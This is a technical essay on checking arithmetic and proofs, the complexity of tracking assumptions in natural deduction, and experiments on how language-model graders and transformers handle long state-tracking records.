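A test modulo 9 would always catch a single close carry error but never a pure misalignment, the main type of error Bie and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Choosing a prime at random, after seeing the claim, protects against every kind of error. Suppose someone claims a 2,000-digit product. The error has at most 2,000 digits, so at most 333 primes above a million can divide it. There are 586,081 primes between one million and ten million, so a check with a random one misses the error with probability below 1 in 1,700. A second, independent prime lowers this to below 1 in 2.8 million.

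These tests need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they fail for a savings table with rounded balances. They also fail for a claimed power modulo a large number, because each reduction subtracts an unknown multiple of that number.

Freivalds' test similarly checks a product of two large matrices. It tests whether AB = C by choosing a random column r of zeros and ones, calculating Br, multiplying the result by A, and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, while calculating AB by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

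If C is wrong, at least one of its entries differs from the true product. With the other digits of r fixed, changing the digit that multiplies that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. A wrong matrix therefore passes each trial with probability at most one half. For example, if the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and those of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), the last entry of the product is 50. If someone gives it as 51, setting r to (0, 1) or (1, 1) exposes the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. A wrong answer passes 20 independent trials with probability below one in a million.

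Freivalds' test reduces the amount of work but not the number of steps that must be done in order. For a product of 1,000 matrices, the grader must multiply the random vector r by the last matrix, then multiply the result by the one before it, and so on through all 1,000.

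## Does checking one proof step require following the whole proof?

To check that a line of a proof follows from the earlier lines it cites, a grader needs to read only those lines. But the line may also depend on an assumption the author made for the sake of argument many pages earlier. To find out, the grader may have to trace citations through the whole proof, unless the author has noted which assumptions each line depends on.

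Checking a proof therefore involves two grading jobs.

- The step check. Input: one line of a proof, the rule it uses and the lines it cites. Output: yes if the rule produces that line from those lines, otherwise no.
- The assumption check. Input: a whole proof, one of its lines and a list of assumptions. Output: yes if the line rests on no assumption outside the list, otherwise no.

In a correct proof, every line passes the step check and the last line also passes the assumption check. Oswald and Rozek (2023), in *Parallel Verification of Natural Deduction Proof Graphs*, separate the two checks the same way in software that checks proofs on several processor threads.

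### Discharging an assumption

Sam lives in a shared house with a spare key. The housemates know that if Sam used the key on Friday, Sam was in town. They also know that Sam was not in town. They argue: "Suppose Sam used the key. Then Sam was in town. But Sam was not in town. So Sam did not use the key."

Logicians call the supposition an assumption and say that the last sentence discharges it. The conclusion no longer depends on the assumption, because the housemates have shown that the assumption contradicts what they know, though "Sam was in town" still depends on it. An argument can also discharge an assumption by turning it into a condition. If supposing A leads to B, then "if A, then B" holds without the supposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described formal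 systems for this kind of reasoning, called natural deduction, in 1934.

The next proof adds a fact about the door's electronic log. Its premises count as assumptions that nobody discharges.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Sam used the key, the log has an entry | premise | 1 |
| 2 | If Sam used the key, Sam was in town | premise | 2 |
| 3 | Sam was not in town | premise | 3 |
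| 4 | Sam used the key | assumption | 4 |
| 5 | The log has an entry | from 1 and 4 | 1, 4 |
| 6 | Sam was in town | from 2 and 4 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Sam did not use the key | 3 and 6 conflict, discharging 4 | 2, 3 |
| 8 | The log has an entry, and Sam did not use the key | from 5 and 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Suppose the housemates claim that line 8 follows from the three premises and start looking for an intruder. Every line passes the step check, but their claim is wrong. If nobody used the key and the log is empty, all three premises are true and line 8 is false. Line 7 no longer depends on assumption 4, but line 8 does because it cites line 5.

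### Proofs that never discharge anything

Many formal proofs avoid this problem because they contain no temporary assumptions. *Quantum Automating TC^0-Frege Is LWE-Hard* (2024) defines a Frege system as one in which each line of a proof is either an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

A different clerk can check each line of a proof, confirming that the lines it cites come earlier and that the formulas fit the rule. For the rule "from A and 'if A, then B', infer B", the second cited line must be the first cited line, followed by an arrow and the line being checked. The clerks can all work at the same time. If every clerk approves, the first line is right, so the second is right, and so on to the end.

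The clerks also have to find where a long formula divides, which is at the connective outside all the inner brackets. Threshold gates can count brackets, so the whole check is in TC0. If each bracket has a number that it shares only with its partner, the clerks only have to compare text, and the check is in AC0.

Published work on this question studies which proof formats are possible. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that any proof system with a polynomial-time checker can be efficiently translated into one with an AC0 checker. The translated proof can include the old checker's intermediate results. This doesn't classify proofs as originally written, so the clerks' argument is still necessary.

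### Ways to record assumptions

Once a proof discharges assumptions, the notation matters. The table shows how the fault in line 8 appears in four notations.

| Notation | What the author writes | Where the fault appears | Assumption check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Fitch) | a box around lines 4 to 6 | line 8 cites line 5, inside a closed box | TC0 |
| Lists (Suppes and Lemmon) | the assumptions beside each line | a list of 1, 2, 3 at line 8 omits line 5's assumption 4 | AC0 |
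| Tree (Gentzen) | a fresh copy of a line for each use | line 7 discharges only one of two copies of assumption 4 | TC0 |
| Citations only | the line numbers in each reason | a route runs from 8 to 5 to 4 | NL-complete |

Jaśkowski drew a box around everything that followed from a supposition, and Frederic Fitch's 1952 version keeps only the left edge of the box. Lines outside a finished box may not cite lines inside it, although the rule that closes the box may use its contents. A grader can treat the start and end of each box as a pair of brackets and use threshold gates to count how many boxes are open after each bracket. A line remains available until that count first drops below what it was at that line, so the grader can test every citation at the same time.

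Boxes sometimes make a line look as if it depends on an assumption when it doesn't. If the housemates repeated line 3 inside the box, no line outside could cite the copy, even though the copy doesn't depend on assumption 4. This restriction can force an author to repeat a line, but it never makes an invalid proof pass.

Textbooks by Patrick Suppes (1957) and E. J. Lemmon (1965) put a list of assumptions beside every line, like the last column of the eight-line proof. To check a list, a clerk combines the lists of the cited lines and removes any assumption that the step discharges. Line 5 lists assumptions 1 and 4, and line 7 lists 2 and 3, so line 8 must list 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the 4 were missing, a clerk could find the mistake by reading only lines 5, 7 and 8. Oswald and Rozek call parallel checking trivial when the lists are available. But the lists can take up a lot of space. A proof of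 1,000 lines that each rest on 100 assumptions needs 100,000 entries.

Gentzen drew proofs as trees and copied a line whenever a second step needed it. Each copy of an assumption then has only one route to the conclusion, and a grader can look along that route for the step that discharges it. If the tree is written in nested brackets, finding that step is again bracket matching. But copying can double the size of the tree with each level of reuse, just as expanding a spreadsheet into one formula can.

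If lines are shared and there are no lists, a grader has to examine the routes. *Proof compression and NP versus PSPACE. Part 2* (2019) defines a proof with shared lines as complete if every route from its conclusion back to an assumption passes a step that discharges that assumption. In the example, the route from 8 through 7 and 6 to 4 passes such a step, but the route through 5 doesn't. The definition is sound, although the paper's main claim, that NP and PSPACE are equal, is not established. In *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims* (2022), Chavrimootoo, Ferland and colleagues found a confusion between two logics in the paper's argument.

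### Why citations alone make the check NL-complete

The assumption check is in NL when the proof gives only citations. A computer can guess an assumption that isn't on the list, then guess a path back to it from the line being checked, one citation at a time. It has to remember only the assumption and its current place. The guess fails if a step on the path discharges the assumption. This procedure finds unwanted assumptions, but the grader has to confirm that there are none. That problem is also in NL, by a theorem that Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved independently in 1987.

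We can show that the check is also NL-hard by translating a map of one-way streets into a proof whose lines all read "p" or "p and p". The translation has three parts.

1. Make as many copies of the map as it has crossings, and put them in order. Each street now leads from its start in one copy to its end in the next, so no route can loop back. A traveller may also wait at a crossing, which leads to the same crossing in the next copy.
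2. In the first copy, write the assumption "p" for the station and the premise "p" for every other crossing.
3. In each later copy, begin with the crossing's line from the copy before. For each street that leads to the crossing, add two lines. The first is "p and p", which cites the crossing's latest line and the line for the street's start in the previous copy. The second is "p", which cites the first.

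Every step follows an elementary rule of logic. The museum's line in the last copy depends on the assumption exactly when a route leads from the station to the museum. A grader that always did the assumption check correctly could therefore solve the street problem, so if TC0 and NL differ, no single-pass grader can do the check correctly on all such proofs. The formulas are trivial, so all of the difficulty comes from following citations.

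This derivation seems to have no published counterpart for natural deduction, but there are closely related results for linear logic, which restricts how often a proof may use each assumption. In *Correctness of Multiplicative Additive Proof Structures is NL-Complete*, Jacobé de Naurois and Mogbil (2008) show that checking the correctness of proofs drawn as graphs is NL-complete. Nguyễn (2020) reports the same classification for a smaller fragment of linear logic.

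Oswald and Rozek's software works out missing lists layer by layer. Assumptions form the first layer, and every other line goes one layer above the highest line it cites. The eight-line proof has four layers: lines 1 to 4, lines 5 and 6, line 7, and line 8. Threads can check all the lines in a layer at the same time, but this doesn't speed up a proof in which each line cites the one before. A faster method makes a table for each assumption that shows which lines cite which, leaving out the steps that discharge that assumption. Squaring the table repeatedly finds routes of up to two steps, then four, then eight, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 lines.

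### Suppositions in ordinary mathematics

Mathematicians seldom number every line of a proof or list what each line depends on. They use phrases to show these dependencies instead, and a grader has to work out which parts of the proof each phrase covers.

When a proof step says only "as shown above", the grader has to find the earlier statement, check that it is as strong as the step requires, and check that it wasn't proved under an assumption that no longer applies. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in which the earlier statement is too weak. An early proposition shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma uses it as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second.

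When a proof splits into cases, each case has its own assumption, and steps that rely on that assumption hold only within that case. If a proof treats even and odd n separately, a fact proved only in the even case can't be used in the odd case or after the split. A conclusion can be used after the split only if both cases reach it.

An author who writes "Let n be an arbitrary whole number" can go on to draw a conclusion about every whole number, but only if the result depends on no further assumption about n. Suppose the author then assumes that n is even and shows that n² is even. The author can't conclude that every square is even, because the result still depends on n being even. The author must first discharge that assumption, which gives "if n is even, then n² is even", and can then extend that statement to every n. Checking this step therefore also requires knowing which assumptions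 are still in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that looking for forbidden assumptions takes time in a long proof.

The same search shows whether an early error affects a later step. If line 12 is wrong, line 300 loses its support only if a chain of citations connects them. The street translation never discharges an assumption, so it also proves that this question is NL-hard.

### Attaching premises to each step

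*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dependency records help language models find mistakes. It used step-by-step solutions to mathematical word problems, most of them written by Llama 3.1 8B. For each step, a model listed the earlier steps that step depended on, then judged the step using only those premises. An ordinary graph search then marked any sound step that depended on a faulty one as an inherited error. In the baseline, the model saw all the earlier steps and had to identify both faulty steps and inherited errors itself.

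The table shows the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly, in solutions to grade-school problems that had reached a wrong answer.

| Model and context | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises it chose | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, premises from the answer key | 96.8 | 60.0 | 41.8 |
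| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it chose | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises from the answer key | 90.2 | 75.3 | 55.6 |

The largest gains were in detecting inherited errors, where a program took over the path search. The program can follow any route from a mistake, but only if the model has caught that mistake, which helps explain why the scores stayed below 60%. Finding the premises was easier, and Llama 3.1 70B identified at least 96% of them on all four problem sets in the study.

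Both models also wrongly rejected more correct steps when they chose the premises themselves. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, this outweighed the improvement on competition problems, and its average accuracy there fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, while GPT-4o's rose from 66.5% to 76.5%. The answer key came from another language model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand and found problems with the key's premises in four and with its error labels in five.

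Planted errors overstated GPT-4o's performance. Using its own premises, it averaged 86.7% on grade-school solutions into which the researchers had inserted a mistake, but only 65.2% on solutions that had gone wrong naturally.

### Step-level grading in 2026

A grader can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so newer tests require graders to locate the error. *FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes binary accuracy, which counts any correct verdict on the whole proof, from exact accuracy, which also requires the grader to name the first faulty step.

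Barkallah and colleagues built a grader that checks a proof one module at a time. A language model first rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, a conclusion and an argument. One graph records which modules use which conclusions, and a second records which modules inherit assumptions from a larger section, such as "let S be a vector space". A separate call to the model checks each module, taking the conclusions that module cites as given. A final call decides which reported problems are serious.

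They compared this grader with the same model reading the original proof as a whole. The models could reason before answering, so neither version graded in a single pass.

- Competition proofs. The test set, Hard2Verify, contains 200 AI-written proofs with a label for every step. Using GPT-5.4 mini and combining eight runs, both graders found about 90% of the faulty steps. The modular one wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
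- Published papers. The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later disclosed. After eight runs, both graders still missed roughly 40% of these errors, although the modular one found more. Both also reported several other problems per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.
- AI attempts at research problems. Expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular grader found 66% of them and the ordinary one 54%. About three quarters of each grader's reports were correct. With so few errors, the gap amounts to about three.

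Variants of the method help to explain the gain on the competition proofs. Grading each original step alone or with the whole solution as context did worse than the full method. Rewriting the proof and grading it in one call still beat the ordinary grader, so stating the dependencies seems to help even when the model reads the whole proof at once. The modules also stayed about the same length as the proofs grew, which suggests that the scope of assumptions in these proofs was shallow enough for short, separate checks.

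### Is judging a single step the real difficulty?

One can object that dependency tracking is a side issue, because most bad proofs fail at a step that is simply wrong. Theory gives this objection some support. A formal proof names the rule behind each step, so checking the step is just pattern matching. An informal proof may say "clearly" and name no rule, so the checker must decide whether the step follows by any argument. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding this even in propositional logic, while the path search takes polynomial time. For statements about whole numbers, no program can decide every case.

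In the premise study, GPT-4o missed 51.8% of the steps that contained their own error when it was given all the earlier steps, and 40.0% when it was given the answer key's premises. The right context therefore removed only about a quarter of GPT-4o's misses, and about a third of Llama 3.1 70B's. These estimates are rough and may overstate the benefit of better context alone, because the method also changed the questions put to the models. The objection doesn't work for inherited errors, though, because each of those steps is sound when read with its premises.

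*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) comes close to testing single steps alone. Each line of its equational proofs follows from the previous line by replacing part of an expression according to a cited equation. The best models could reliably tell correct proofs from broken ones, but their performance fell sharply when they also had to state, for every step, which part of the expression changed, where it was and what replaced it. A grader can therefore reach the right verdict without being able to justify it line by line, even when each step depends only on the previous line and the cited equation.

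A cleaner comparison would test the same model on isolated steps and on the proofs they came from. *ProofGap* (2026) does this for proof writing, with 26,116 single steps from 3,015 exercises alongside the complete theorems, all checked by the proof language Lean. A similar test of grading would need to include natural mistakes, because the planted ones were much easier to find.

Many errors in research mathematics would remain even with better dependency records. Barkallah and colleagues print two of the referees' findings, and a complete list of assumptions beside every line would have exposed neither error. In one proof, the definition of a central object was wrong. In the other, the author asserted without argument that a relation reverses under a certain transformation.

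## At what input length do real graders fail?

Real models fail at very different lengths. A language model with 27 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning usually lost track of five items after two rearrangements. Much smaller models trained only on this task followed hundreds of rearrangements. Some models that reason before answering followed 1,000 swaps without a mistake, while others failed.

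### How far a given depth reaches

The merging method takes one round for every doubling of the number of updates. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that uses four layers for each round and five more overall, so n updates take 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. The design works for every job with a fixed number of possible states, including the rooms.

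Rounding up adds less than one round of four layers. If we reserve four layers for this, d layers are enough for records of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) updates.

| Layers | Length by the rule | Length from counting whole rounds | Length in the paper's introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54 | 64 | 107 |
| 80 | 220,000 | 262,144 | 440,000 |

The introduction's figures are twice the rule's because they leave out the rounding step. With 32 layers, the unrounded formula gives 6.75 rounds, but only six full rounds fit, which combine 64 updates. Models with about 7 billion parameters often have 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Every four extra layers double the length.

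These figures describe what some choice of weights could do in an idealised transformer. Training might never find those weights, and a language model also needs layers to read the text. A better design might do more with the same depth, so the figures aren't upper limits.

When the number of items grows with the record, working space may be a tighter constraint than layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding a route on a map with n crossings needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 crossings. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is 2,097,152 tokens for that map.

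### Training models on rearrangements

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth affects the sequence length trained models can handle. They used A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five items, whose word problem is NC1-complete. Each model read a sequence of rearrangements and had to give the combined result after every entry. Training directly on long sequences didn't work, so they started with two entries and kept doubling the length. A model's effective length was the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time. For each size, they kept the best of several runs.

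They first varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers while keeping the width (the number of values stored at each position) at 512. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the effective length. Each doubling of the length therefore required 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theoretical design.

They then kept the depth at six layers and varied the width w from 128 to 1,024. This time the fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, so doubling the width added only about seven entries.

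| Layers | Width | Effective length by the fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 | tested sizes |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 | tested sizes |
| 24 | 512 | 313 | tested sizes |
| 32 | 512 | 995 | extrapolated |

If the width fit held far beyond the tested sizes, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to reach 313 entries. The figure for 32 layers is also doubtful, because it lies beyond the tested depths and probably beyond the tested lengths. The paper is inconsistent about the maximum length: its main text mentions sequences of up to 1,024 entries, but its appendix gives a maximum of 128 or 512.

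The trained models did better than the theory guarantees. With 24 layers, the theoretical design can complete four rounds, or 16 updates, while the fit gives about 313 updates. But these models learned only one task, from 100 million sequences that gave the right answer after every entry. Few general-purpose models get nearly as much practice at tracking a state.

NC1-hardness may not explain why depth had to grow. In an earlier experiment, Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with two easier collections of 60 updates: a counter modulo 60, and the even rearrangements of four items combined with a counter modulo 5. Order matters in the second, but the group is solvable, so its word problem is a shallow check. Transformers and two state-space models still needed more layers for longer sequences from this group, as they did for A5.

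Merrill and colleagues suggested that either transformers cannot represent a fixed-depth solution for this group or training fails to find one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* rules out the first explanation for an idealised transformer, but its construction needs 32 layers for this group, eight for each of four counters. If the fit for A5 roughly applies here, merging needs fewer than 32 layers for records of several hundred entries. Training may therefore favour merging on short records even when a fixed-depth method exists.

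In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that trained models used merging. They ran a model on two sequences that differed in their first entry, copied internal values from one run into the other, and checked which copies changed the answer. In some models, each layer combined neighbouring stretches of the sequence, as in the merging method. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements, and then merged. The second method was harder to carry out reliably on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no sign of a fixed-depth method, although one exists for three items.

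More training doesn't easily make up for too little depth. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of five items. The models solved sequences of up to six rearrangements but were at chance from twelve, even with eight times as much training. They then changed the design so that the model's output at each position became part of the input at the next, which adds sequential steps as the sequence gets longer. One such model, trained with the help of a recurrent model, solved 96% of sequences of 32 rearrangements and 65% of sequences of 64.

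### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also introduces StateBench, a test with records at each of the paper's four levels, from variables that never change to variables that swap values. A record has between 2 and 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. The researchers derived all four versions from the same record, so the number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same across levels. In the multiple-choice form, a model picks one of five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%.

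They first trained 275-million-parameter models from scratch on records with 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers learned the two easiest levels at those lengths but did not stay accurate on much longer records. Versions with no explicit position information got worse as soon as records exceeded the training lengths. Versions with rotary position embeddings, a common way to mark positions, stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. No transformer fully learned the swaps, even at the training lengths.

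Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels. It also learned the swaps at the training lengths. The version whose update strength β can reach 2 stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths, while the version that limits β to 1 failed on anything longer than the training lengths. Models that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet behaved much like their recurrent part.

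The restricted version's success on additions was unexpected because an earlier proof had shown that it couldn't simulate even a light switch. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the new paper shows that rounding makes a switch possible. If the model stores numbers rounded to multiples of 1/25, one permitted update turns the pair (9/25, 8/25) into (10/25, 7/25), and applying it again restores the original pair.

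Open language models did worse without training on the benchmark. The largest were two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and the other a model that combines attention with recurrent layers. All but the smallest transformer did well when variables never changed. When entries overwrote values, the 7-billion-parameter models got only about 90% right, and their accuracy fell further on inputs longer than most of their training texts. On swaps, every open model did no better than chance at any length.

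Those were each model's best results across six formats for the same record: computer code, instructions for spreadsheet cells, cubes to paint, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay, as in the long-context test RULER. The RULER format was much easier than the spreadsheet one. On the easiest level, some small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format but close to guessing on the same records in the spreadsheet format. The length at which a model fails in one format may therefore be a poor guide to where it fails in another.

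The researchers also asked four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to write out the final state. All did well on the two easiest levels. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest records use about 15 tokens per assignment, so that range is very roughly 700 to 4,000 assignments.

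NC1-hardness cannot explain the failures on additions, because those records are shallow checks, as are the swap records with two or four variables.

### From two events to a thousand

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested both long records and much shorter ones. In the first test, models had to give the result of a list of rearrangements of five items. Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base (0.8 billion parameters) answered 296 of 299 questions correctly when the list had one rearrangement, but 2 of 299 when it had two. Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters) answered 3 of 100 questions about two rearrangements correctly. It usually repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the result.

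The larger model did far better when it wrote out intermediate steps.

| Rearrangements | Right with written steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96 of 100 |
| 4 | 99 of 100 |
| 8 | 100 of 100 |
| 16 and 32 | 50 of 50 at each length |
| 64 | 23 of 25 |
| 128 | 6 of 8 |
| 256 | 1 of 4 |

At 64 or more rearrangements, an answer counts as correct only if every intermediate state was right. The model wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement at the middle lengths and never reached its output limit, so the failures at 256 rearrangements came from mistakes along the way. Lee added the lengths of eight and above after seeing the first results, and the tests at the longest lengths are very small.

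In the second test, ten models read documents in Korean about five people who swap rooms, and had to say where everyone ended up. Five documents had 100 swaps, five had 300 and five had 1,000. These are the results for 1,000 swaps when the models reasoned on their own.

| Models | Documents right, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
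| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

One document happened to end with everyone in their starting room, so answering "nobody moved" every time would have scored one out of five. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored zero because it reached its 32,768-token output limit on every document before giving an answer.

The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol used 2,389, 8,169 and 15,534 for the same swap counts.

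Lee mainly proposes splitting the job. A model reads the document in pieces of 50 lines and lists who swapped with whom, without working out where anyone is. A small program called a register then applies the swaps in order, using a table with the result of every pair of rearrangements. Seven models used this method at all three lengths, and each solved every document. They included GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, which had solved none of the longest documents on their own. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the split reduced the cost by 55% and cut the median time for 1,000 swaps from 136.1 to 10.4 seconds, partly because the model read the pieces in parallel.

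A version for models whose internals are accessible reads the events without generating text. Lee trained a small add-on that identifies each rearrangement from the internal values of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, which had almost always failed with two rearrangements. The add-on read all 43,687 rearrangements correctly in each of 299 inputs. On a new machine, it read 298 of 299 inputs correctly. In the other input, it misread entry 278, and the register was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

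The room-swap documents have a fixed format, so the split's reading task was easy. A simple text-matching program with no language model also solved all 15 documents, taking 0.26 milliseconds for each of the longest. Reading ordinary prose was much harder. Lee tested a trained model on 500 comments from software projects that implied a change to a recorded field. The model identified the new value in 68.8% of them, while a method based on how often each value occurred got 61.0%. On questions about earlier conversations, adding a register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 94.7% to 86.0%.

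With only five documents per length, one failure changes a score by 20 percentage points. Lee, the sole author, works for Attractor Dynamics Inc. The paper withholds the trained readers and grants no patent licence, so the company probably has a commercial interest in the split.

### Running out of room to reason

Lee also reran part of StateBench and recorded when models hit the 16,384-token output limit. Each row of the table covers 30 records of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

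| Model and records | Right alone | Reached the limit | Right with four times the limit and high effort | Right with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, additions, 32,000 | 17 | 13 | not tested | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, swaps, 32,000 | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, additions, 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, additions, 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
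| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got every addition record it finished right, so its 13 failures there came from the token limit. The GPT-6 models failed even though they rarely reached the limit, and a much higher limit hardly helped them. A low score on a long record can therefore mean that a model lost track of the state or that it ran out of tokens, so a test has to report the two kinds of failure separately.

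### How much reasoning the theory requires

The number of reasoning steps matters, not just whether a model reasons at all. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what an idealised transformer can do when it writes a given number of tokens before answering. The first row of the table uses a sharper limit from their 2025 work.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can do |
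|---|---|
| a multiple of log n | only problems in TC0 |
| a multiple of n | every job with a fixed number of states |
| a multiple of n² | find a route on a map of one-way streets |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

Very short reasoning adds nothing because a circuit can try every possibility. If a model writes 2 log₂ n symbols, each 0 or 1, only n² sequences are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each symbol after the ones before it. Exactly one sequence passes, and the circuit uses the answer that follows it.

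If a model can write a number of tokens proportional to n, it can write the new state after each update, so each pass only has to apply one update to a state already written down. The result describes how the token count grows with n, so the number of tokens per update can differ between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits this pattern, with a steady 30 tokens per swap. GPT-6.2 Sol used only about 11 per swap at 1,000 swaps, though it got one of the five documents wrong.

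At 30 tokens per swap, a grader would reach a 16,384-token limit after about 550 swaps. At the roughly 240 tokens that Qwen3.8-27B wrote per rearrangement, it would reach the limit after fewer than 70 rearrangements.

### What causes the failures

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls connecting formal limits to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. The experiments above make some progress by ruling out possible explanations.

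When a model fails to combine two rearrangements, training is the more likely reason, since a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters learned to combine six. NC1-hardness cannot be the reason, because there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and a table of the answers needs very little depth. Training is also the more likely reason that the StateBench transformers lost track of variables that never change, since a shallow method exists and they didn't learn one that works at greater lengths.

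Misreading explains little of the failure on records with a fixed format. In Lee's tests, all seven models that used the split at every length identified every swap correctly, including models that could not follow the swaps. But misreading does matter for smaller models, because a single mistake usually spoils the final state. Two models with 4 billion parameters misread 1 of 4,950 swaps and 2 of 5,000. If a model independently misreads one swap in 5,000, it has about an 82% chance of reading 1,000 swaps without an error.

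A long input alone is not enough to cause failure. The frontier models in StateBench did well on overwriting at lengths where they failed on additions, even though both kinds of record had the same number of variables and assignments. They had more trouble when the answer depended on many earlier entries. Trained models were also less accurate on swap records when more of the assignments could affect the final state.

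That leaves little direct evidence that NC1-hardness caused any particular failure. The A5 experiments fit the theory best, because the depth needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the length. But depth also had to grow for a solvable group. A clearer test would compare records of four items with records of five, keeping the wording, lengths and amount of training the same. The records would need to be long enough that a fixed-depth method takes fewer layers than merging. If NC1-hardness matters in practice, models should eventually handle longer records of four items without extra depth, but still need extra depth for longer records of five.

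### Limits that need no conjecture

The argument that a fixed-depth transformer must eventually fail on the rooms assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Researchers have proved limits for some other jobs without any such assumption.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a limit on how well one transformer layer can combine two lookups, such as finding Dana's manager in one table and that manager's office in another. A table with n entries, each with n possible values, holds n log₂ n bits. A layer with H attention heads, dimension d and p bits per number can pass only about H(d + 1)p bits to the position that answers. If this limit is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong. With 32 heads, dimension 4,096 and 16 bits per number, this happens once each table has about 124,000 entries.

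Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such limit for any fixed number of layers. The task in their proof is a longer chain of lookups, in which each step uses the previous result and another part of the question. For example, the question might name a person and a weekday. One table gives each person's team, and another gives the room each team uses on each weekday. The prompt starts with the table needed last and ends with the question.

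In most current language models, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so what the model computes at the tables cannot depend on the question. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the size of a model with L layers must grow as some power of the prompt's length for it to do L lookups. A small model with L + 1 layers can do the job, and so can a small one-layer model that writes down the result of each lookup. This proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that written reasoning can let a much smaller transformer do the same job.

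The theorem doesn't predict failures at practical lengths. It applies when Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where d is now the dimension of each head and n is the length of the prompt. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits per number, Hdp is 65,536, so even for a single layer the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens. It also doesn't show that the job is outside TC0, since a fixed number of lookups takes a fixed number of rounds.

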